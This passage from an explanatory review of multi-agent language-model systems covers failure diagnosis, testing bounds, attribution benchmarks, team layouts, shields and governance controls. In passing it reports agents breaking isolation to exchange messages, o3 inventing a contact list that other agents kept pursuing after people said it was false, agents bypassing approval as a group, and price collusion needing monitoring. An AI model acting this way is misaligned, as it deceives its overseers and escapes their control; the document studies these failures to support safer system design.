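To check whether a failing run and a normal run could leave the same logs, an algorithm has to match the two runs event by event. Nothing fixes the order of events across different logs, so the algorithm may get arbitrarily far ahead in one log before it finds a match in another, and no fixed amount of memory is enough. If the system numbers all events in one common order, the logs merge into one and the question becomes decidable. Developers who control the whole system can often number events this way.

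An easier problem is to check whether a failure is codiagnosable, meaning that within some fixed number of steps, at least one observer can be certain of it from its own log. Wenbin Qiu and Ratnesh Kumar showed in 2006 how to do this in polynomial time for a fixed number of observers. Their method searches for a failing run and, for each observer, a normal run that looks the same to that observer. The normal runs can differ between observers, so the method can compare each one with the failing run separately. With 250 states and two observers, it has to search roughly 250³, or 15.6 million, combinations. The password leak would fail this check because neither string alone shows that anything is wrong.

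### What a clean test record shows

Teams of language models are too complex to check state by state, so most evidence about them has to come from running them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, recommends testing the whole system in stages, starting with simulations and gradually allowing more potential for real harm. It also recommends combining several kinds of evidence, such as data from real use, comparisons with a baseline and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures.

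Suppose a system completes N independent test runs without failing. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate we can't exclude with 95% confidence, which is

p ≈ 3/N.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A system that runs a million times a year could still fail about 1,000 times.

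This bound assumes that the runs are independent. If 100 scenarios are each repeated 30 times with almost no variation, the 3,000 runs may provide little more evidence than 100 runs, which would only show that the failure rate is below 3%. In OpenAI's July 2026 tests, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages, so their runs were not independent.

The bound also stops applying when the mix of agents changes. Suppose a company has ten agents and has tested all 210 possible teams of four. Adding an eleventh agent creates 120 new, untested teams. If those teams handle a tenth of the work and always fail, the overall failure rate is at least 10%, whatever the earlier tests found. Updating the model behind an existing agent can have the same effect.

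Testing the whole system may not even be possible. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that a company loses control over the whole system when its agents share a platform with other companies' agents. On the open internet, the company may not know in advance which agents its own will meet. Their report lists multi-agent evaluation among the gaps researchers still need to fill.

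### Failures that nobody notices

Observing no failures in N runs bounds only the rate of failures that the check can detect. If the check misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the total failure rate doubles from about 3/N to about 6/N.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied silent failures, in which an agent leaves a customer service task unfinished but reports no error. A language model, Mistral-24B, judged whether each of 660 runs had failed, and it called 99% of them failures. Its stated probabilities ranked the runs no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of a database, and a failed conversation could end as politely as a successful one.

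A monitor that compared an agent's internal activity with its activity in successful runs ranked a random failed run above a random successful one 79% of the time, compared with 64% for a rule based only on transcript length. For failures without any tool errors, the monitor's figure was 62%. These tests used single agents. In a team, every agent's internal activity might look normal even when the agents' actions are incompatible.

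### Which agent, and which step?

Once someone notices a failure, developers need to find its source. Failure attribution usually means identifying the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake that made the run fail. The standard benchmark since 2025 has been Who&When, which has records of 184 failed runs, 126 by teams that an algorithm assembled and 58 by teams that people designed. According to Naagarajan and Streif, the original study reported that the decisive step was identified with 25.5% accuracy in the first group and 8.8% in the second.

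Newer methods mostly change how they present the record to the model. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has a model draw a graph of which steps influenced which, then trace the error backwards through it. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and follows the handoffs between agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains small models for the task.

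The table shows the highest step accuracy these papers report on each benchmark. LongRCA contains much longer runs. TraceElephant records what each agent received as well as what it produced.

| Benchmark | Failures | Right agent | Right step | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, assembled by algorithm | 126 | 71.2% | 55.2% | influence graph with Claude Opus 5 |
| Who&When, designed by people | 58 | 62.1% | 36.2% | RAFFLES with Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
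| TraceElephant | 220 | 47.0% | 38.4% | a small model trained by reinforcement learning |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 52.3% | 23.6% | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash |

Run length probably explains part of the difference. The average run has 8.7 steps in the first row, 51.6 in the second and 156 in the last. The conditions also differ. For instance, the model in the second row knew the correct answer to the original task, while those in the first and last rows did not.

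The sets are small, so some improvements amount to only a few cases. Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 58 of 125 runs when it read the raw log, and in 69 when it used the influence graph. On teams designed by people, using the graph identified the right step in 17 of 58 runs, which only matched the best earlier result that Bakish and colleagues list for methods that aren't given the task's answer.

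A method for diagnosing failures can look better than it is when judged only by how often it names the right agent. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the failures in teams designed by people, but the right step in only 6.9%. Naming the right agent but the wrong step gives a developer little help in fixing the problem.

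### Missing inputs and easy labels

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, introduced TraceElephant because Who&When records mostly leave out the agents' inputs. They estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the outputs alone. In their tests, a model given only the outputs correctly identified the step responsible for a failure 17% of the time and the agent responsible 54% of the time. With the full record, those figures rose to 30% and 66%. The inputs show what information each agent had when it acted, and without them a reasonable action based on bad information can look like a mistake.

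Even with full records, experts did not always agree. Their initial labels had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent at fault and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. One difficulty is deciding which agent to blame when one makes an error and another fails to catch it. Chen and colleagues blame the second agent if checking was its job, because the run could still have succeeded until then.

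Researchers can avoid disagreements by inserting errors themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays the start of a successful run exactly and then introduces a mistake. This method produced 12,326 failures with known causes. Su and colleagues report step accuracy of up to 72.4% on this benchmark. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found giveaway cues in Who&When Pro. On another benchmark, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but only because its better results on inserted errors offset its worse results on natural ones.

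A step's position alone can also predict whether it is labeled as the failure. On the data that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of their customer service failures, the agent gave up, and the label marks the point where it stopped. They replayed 596 failed runs to look for a step that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66. On those 66 runs, choosing the last step did little better than chance.

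### Replaying the failure

A more direct test of a diagnosis is whether it fixes the run. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test this with single agents in a simulated back office:

1. Show a model the failed run, and have it choose one step and a replacement action.
2. Restore the simulation to just before that step and carry out the replacement.
3. Let the original agent continue five times and record how often it succeeds.
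4. Do the same with the original action, and subtract that success rate.

The last step removes successes the agent would have had anyway on another try. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step reduced its improvement from 45.2 points to 28.1, so the last-step rule is a poor guide here.

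Finding a mistake afterwards is also different from preventing it. In a second test, models watched the same runs unfold without knowing whether they would fail, and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement fell from 45.2 points in the first test to 30.6 in the second. It tended to step in early and have the agent read something, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference between the two.

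Replay is harder to interpret when several agents cause a failure together. In Cat and Dog, suppose Alice uses "light on" for the cat and Bob takes it to mean the dog. Changing either agent's action would repair the game, so replay can't show which one was wrong. In the tiger game, suppose both agents open the tiger's door and lose 50. If just one of them had listened instead, the team would have lost 101, and if just one had opened the other door, it would have lost 100. If both had opened the other door, it would have earned 20, but a replay that changes one action at a time would not reveal a mistake.

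## Which ways of organising agents reduce these failures?

A team's layout is the pattern of who sends messages to whom and who checks whose work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together
- peers discuss the task over several rounds until they agree
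- a coordinator gives subtasks to subordinates, then checks and combines their work
- a hybrid team has a coordinator, but its subordinates can also exchange some messages.

The study tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the same tools, prompts and total computing budget for every layout. The table shows the average share of tasks solved on five of its six benchmarks.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent | Peers | Coordinator |
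|---|---|---|---|---|
| financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | **63%** |
| web research | 32% | 21% | **35%** | 32% |
| office work | 63% | 56% | **66%** | 62% |
| fixing software | **52%** | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| crafting in Minecraft | **57%** | 17% | 33% | 28% |

Financial analysis splits easily, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Crafting an object takes a few steps that depend on each other, but coordinators still divided it up, for instance by having one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory. When total computation is fixed, every message leaves less for the task itself, so teams with more computation might lose less performance.

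On the sixth benchmark, which tests command-line tasks, independent agents matched the single agent and coordinator teams did worse. Across all six benchmarks, coordinator teams solved an average of 43.9% of tasks, compared with 45.5% for single agents.

Kim and colleagues advise against using a team if one agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks. But on office work, a single agent solved 63% of the tasks and a team of peers still did slightly better. The statistical term that tests this rule is also no longer significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks.

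### Does a coordinator stop errors?

Kim and colleagues used records of the runs to estimate how much extra work errors caused compared with a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. They reported that failed tasks increased much less, by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. After accounting for other differences, they found no significant link between the extra-work factors and success.

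The program also combined the independent agents' answers in an unusually weak way. It did not compare them or take a vote, so it could not catch an error that only one agent made.

A coordinator can catch a subordinate's mistake before passing it on, but its own mistakes can reach everyone. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors spread faster through a central agent than among peers. Feedback can help contain errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes MAS-FIRE, a test in which researchers inserted faults into three layouts of agents. Those with feedback loops neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made a one-way pipeline fail.

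Messages can also lose information each time an agent forwards them. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) planted traceable facts in teams running GPT-4.1 mini, a small, older model. Teams with direct links kept 96% to 100% of the facts. Teams that passed them along a branching tree kept 78%, and teams in which several chains merged kept 50%.

### When the coordinator becomes the weak point

A coordinator has to read everyone's reports, so its workload grows with the team. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced failures in four kinds of system and attributed 32.4% to subordinates and a large majority to the coordinator. This difference may be partly because a coordinator takes part in every task and can be blamed for missing another agent's error.

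More reasoning made some coordinators worse. When GPT-5 coordinated seven subordinates, lowering its reasoning effort raised the share of correct steps from 25% to 30% and cut token use by about 69%. Zhu and colleagues think the model's own reasoning crowded out the subordinates' reports.

In the web research tests by Kim and colleagues, a weak coordinator with strong subordinates did better than a strong coordinator with weak subordinates in all three model families, so the coordinator should not always be the strongest model.

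In *Proxifield*, Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested larger teams in a simulated search for survivors at sea. The share of searchers that rescued someone fell from 75% with five drones and a coordinator to 33% with 25 drones, although the number of survivors grew with the team.

In an alternative to the coordinator, each drone states its plans and the information it needs. A fixed program then connects drones that have related plans or information useful to each other. With 25 drones, this method earned 53% more reward than the coordinator.

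In another test, each agent had an 80% chance of dropping out permanently by the end. Teams with a coordinator kept 39% of their usual reward, about the same as drones that never communicated, because the coordinator could drop out too. Teams using the new method kept 74%. However, each result averages only five runs, and the program that connected the drones never failed, although every drone depended on it.

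A larger team isn't necessarily more efficient. In the web development tests of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents.

### Dividing a shared limit

Agents can prevent some failures without a coordinator. As in the earlier contract example with a job queue, the total stays within its limit if each agent keeps to a fixed allowance, but some capacity may go to waste. Suppose ten agents share a service that can handle 1,000 requests a minute, and each has an allowance of 100. If three agents want to send 250 requests each and seven want to send 20 each, the total demand is 890, which the service could handle. But the three busy agents can send only 100 each, so the service receives 3 × 100 + 7 × 20 = 440 requests.

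Agents can recover the other 450 requests by transferring allowances. Each quiet agent has 80 requests to spare and each busy one needs another 150, so each of the three busy agents needs transfers from at least two quiet ones. That takes at least six transfers, plus any messages to find out who has spare capacity.

In each transfer, the giver must lower its allowance before the receiver raises its own. If the message gets lost in between, the team wastes some capacity but stays within the limit. If the receiver went first, both agents could briefly use the same allowance.

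A coordinator could arrange the transfers more easily, and if it crashed, the limit would still hold because every agent could continue with its current allowance. If all requests pass through one gateway, the gateway can count them, and the agents don't need allowances.

This kind of rule would address flooding like that in the job-queue experiment, as long as it counted attempted requests as well as accepted ones. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on such rules, but notes that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions, motivations and willingness to collaborate.

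### Constrained Dec-POMDPs

Some limits depend on chance, so agents cannot simply divide them up. A constrained Dec-POMDP adds a cost c(s, a) to the model and looks for the joint policy that maximizes V(π) subject to

E[ c(s₀, a₀) + … + c(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁) ] ≤ d,

where d is the highest average cost that the designer will accept.

In the three-step tiger game, for example, the best plan has a 4.4% chance that at least one agent opens the tiger's door. If the designer allowed at most a 1% chance, the agents would have to listen at every step and lose 6 points, because any fixed plan that ever opens a door has at least a 1.1% chance of opening the tiger's.

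Randomising can help when the agents face a constraint, but not otherwise. If they draw a shared random number beforehand and use the best plan 22% of the time, the overall risk is 1% and the expected loss falls to about 3.5. But the risk is still 4.4% whenever they use that plan, so a limit on average risk is poorly suited to harms that must never happen.

Planning is no easier in the worst case, because a constrained problem with a very high d is just an ordinary Dec-POMDP.

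### Shields that block unsafe actions

A shield is software that checks actions before they take effect and replaces those that could lead to a failure. It also has to prevent actions that are harmless now but make a later failure unavoidable. With a known model and a visible state, a designer can work out which actions to allow as follows:

1. List all states that are not failures.
2. Remove any state in which every joint action might lead to a state outside the list.
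3. Repeat until no more states need removing.
4. Allow a joint action only if every possible next state is on the list.

A central shield sees all the proposed actions together. At the motorway junction, the team earns −4 if both traffic lights use long green phases, 5 if only one does and 4 if neither does. If both propose long phases, a central shield can shorten one, and the team earns 5 instead of −4.

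Separate shields must each allow a set of actions, B₁ and B₂, such that any action from B₁ is safe in combination with any action from B₂. If both lights follow the same rule, neither may use a long phase, and the team earns 4. The team can still earn 5 if the designer lets only one particular light use long phases, but then the lights cannot swap roles when traffic changes unless they communicate.

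Separate shields also have less information than a central one. Each must allow for every state that fits its agent's local history, so it may block many safe actions. A central shield avoids some of this unnecessary blocking, but it adds a delay and another single point of failure.

In 2021, Ingy ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested a central shield and a set of smaller shields on simulated teams, and both approaches kept the agents safe while they learned. In 2022, Daniel Melcer and colleagues showed how to split a central shield into separate ones that don't communicate. These guarantees depend on an accurate model, so a shield whose designer did not know about the junction would allow both long phases.

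### Six common safeguards

Designers of language-model teams rarely have such a model, so they use less formal safeguards.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| separate tasks | conflicting or duplicated work | tested: large gains on tasks that split easily, large losses on sequential ones |
| explicit shared conventions | agents interpreting a signal differently | tested in small games, with mixed results |
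| mixed models | many agents making the same mistake | tested for accuracy, with little or no gain |
| narrow permissions | harmless abilities that combine to do harm | proved for combinations that the designer knows about |
| reversible actions | mistakes that people discover late | argued for |
| referral to a person | conflicting instructions | seen in experiments, but mainly argued for |

Assigning roles in a prompt made little difference in Anthropic's game-building experiment, so it is not enough to separate tasks. Written coordination principles helped mismatched agents in Cat and Dog but made other agents too cautious.

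Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of mixing them. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models by Elliot Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In the scaling study, adding weaker models to teams with a coordinator lowered the teams' web research scores by 12.6 percentage points on average. Mixed teams of peers gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. These tests measured average accuracy, so mixing models might still prevent some rare joint failures.

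A team of different models can also come to share a false belief. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment called AI Village, in which OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A label showing who created the file, and from what source, might have helped more than adding another model.

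Narrow permissions work best when a designer can remove one part of a dangerous combination. For example, if no agent on a team can send external email, the team can't use it to leak the customer records that one of its agents reads. If the team needs both to read the records and to send email, its agents can work with placeholders instead of real customer details. A separate program then fills in only the details that the recipient may see.

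Reversible actions give people time to find a mistake. An organisation can save checkpoints of its own systems, but it can't retrieve data that another company has already received.

When agents have incompatible instructions, it is appropriate to refer the conflict to a person, and many agents in Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages asked for this. But this works only if people have time to decide. If 80 agents each send one request an hour and a reviewer needs two minutes per request, the team needs three full-time reviewers. Agents may also bypass approval as a group even if each would wait for it when alone, as the off-switch game shows.

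### The Australian controls

Reid and colleagues' August 2026 report for the Australian government lists controls for agents under one organisation and for agents from several organisations that share rules and a platform. The table shows some of these controls.

| Problem | One organisation | Several organisations |
|---|---|---|
| misunderstood messages | fixed fields for handoffs, and instructions to ask when information is missing | agreed meanings for key terms, and a way to settle disputes |
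| errors or attacks that spread | a check of the final result against the original task, and checkpoints to return to | monitored channels, and tags that show where each instruction came from |
| false agreement | votes that agents cast without seeing each other's answers | shared testing of all the agents together |
| unauthorised actions | less authority at each delegation, and a new permission check before each sensitive action | written confirmation of a deal's terms, and a cooling-off period |
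| overused resources | caps on the number of sub-agents and what they use | quotas or prices, and circuit breakers that slow or stop everyone |
| price collusion | monitoring of messages and reasoning | monitoring of prices across all sellers, and suspension of colluding agents |
| unclear responsibility | an identity and a named owner for each agent | shared identities, and logs that nobody can secretly alter |

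When agents belong to several organisations, some controls have to apply to every organisation. A company that limits its own agents' use of a shared resource may leave more for its competitors, and a seller that profits from collusion has little reason to look for it.

Reid and colleagues say only that these controls could work "in principle", and leave each organisation to weigh the risks and costs of using them. Much of their evidence shows that the failures happen, not that the controls prevent them. For example, they cite simulations in which language models quickly used up shared fisheries and pastures. These results are a reason to consider quotas, but they do not show how well a particular quota would work.

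Some of the controls also have drawbacks. Secret triggers make a circuit breaker harder to exploit, but they make it harder for honest agents to plan around a shutdown. Fixed fields for handoffs can expose missing information, as in the report's example of a travel request without a departure airport, but they cannot stop two companies from interpreting a field called "deadline" differently.
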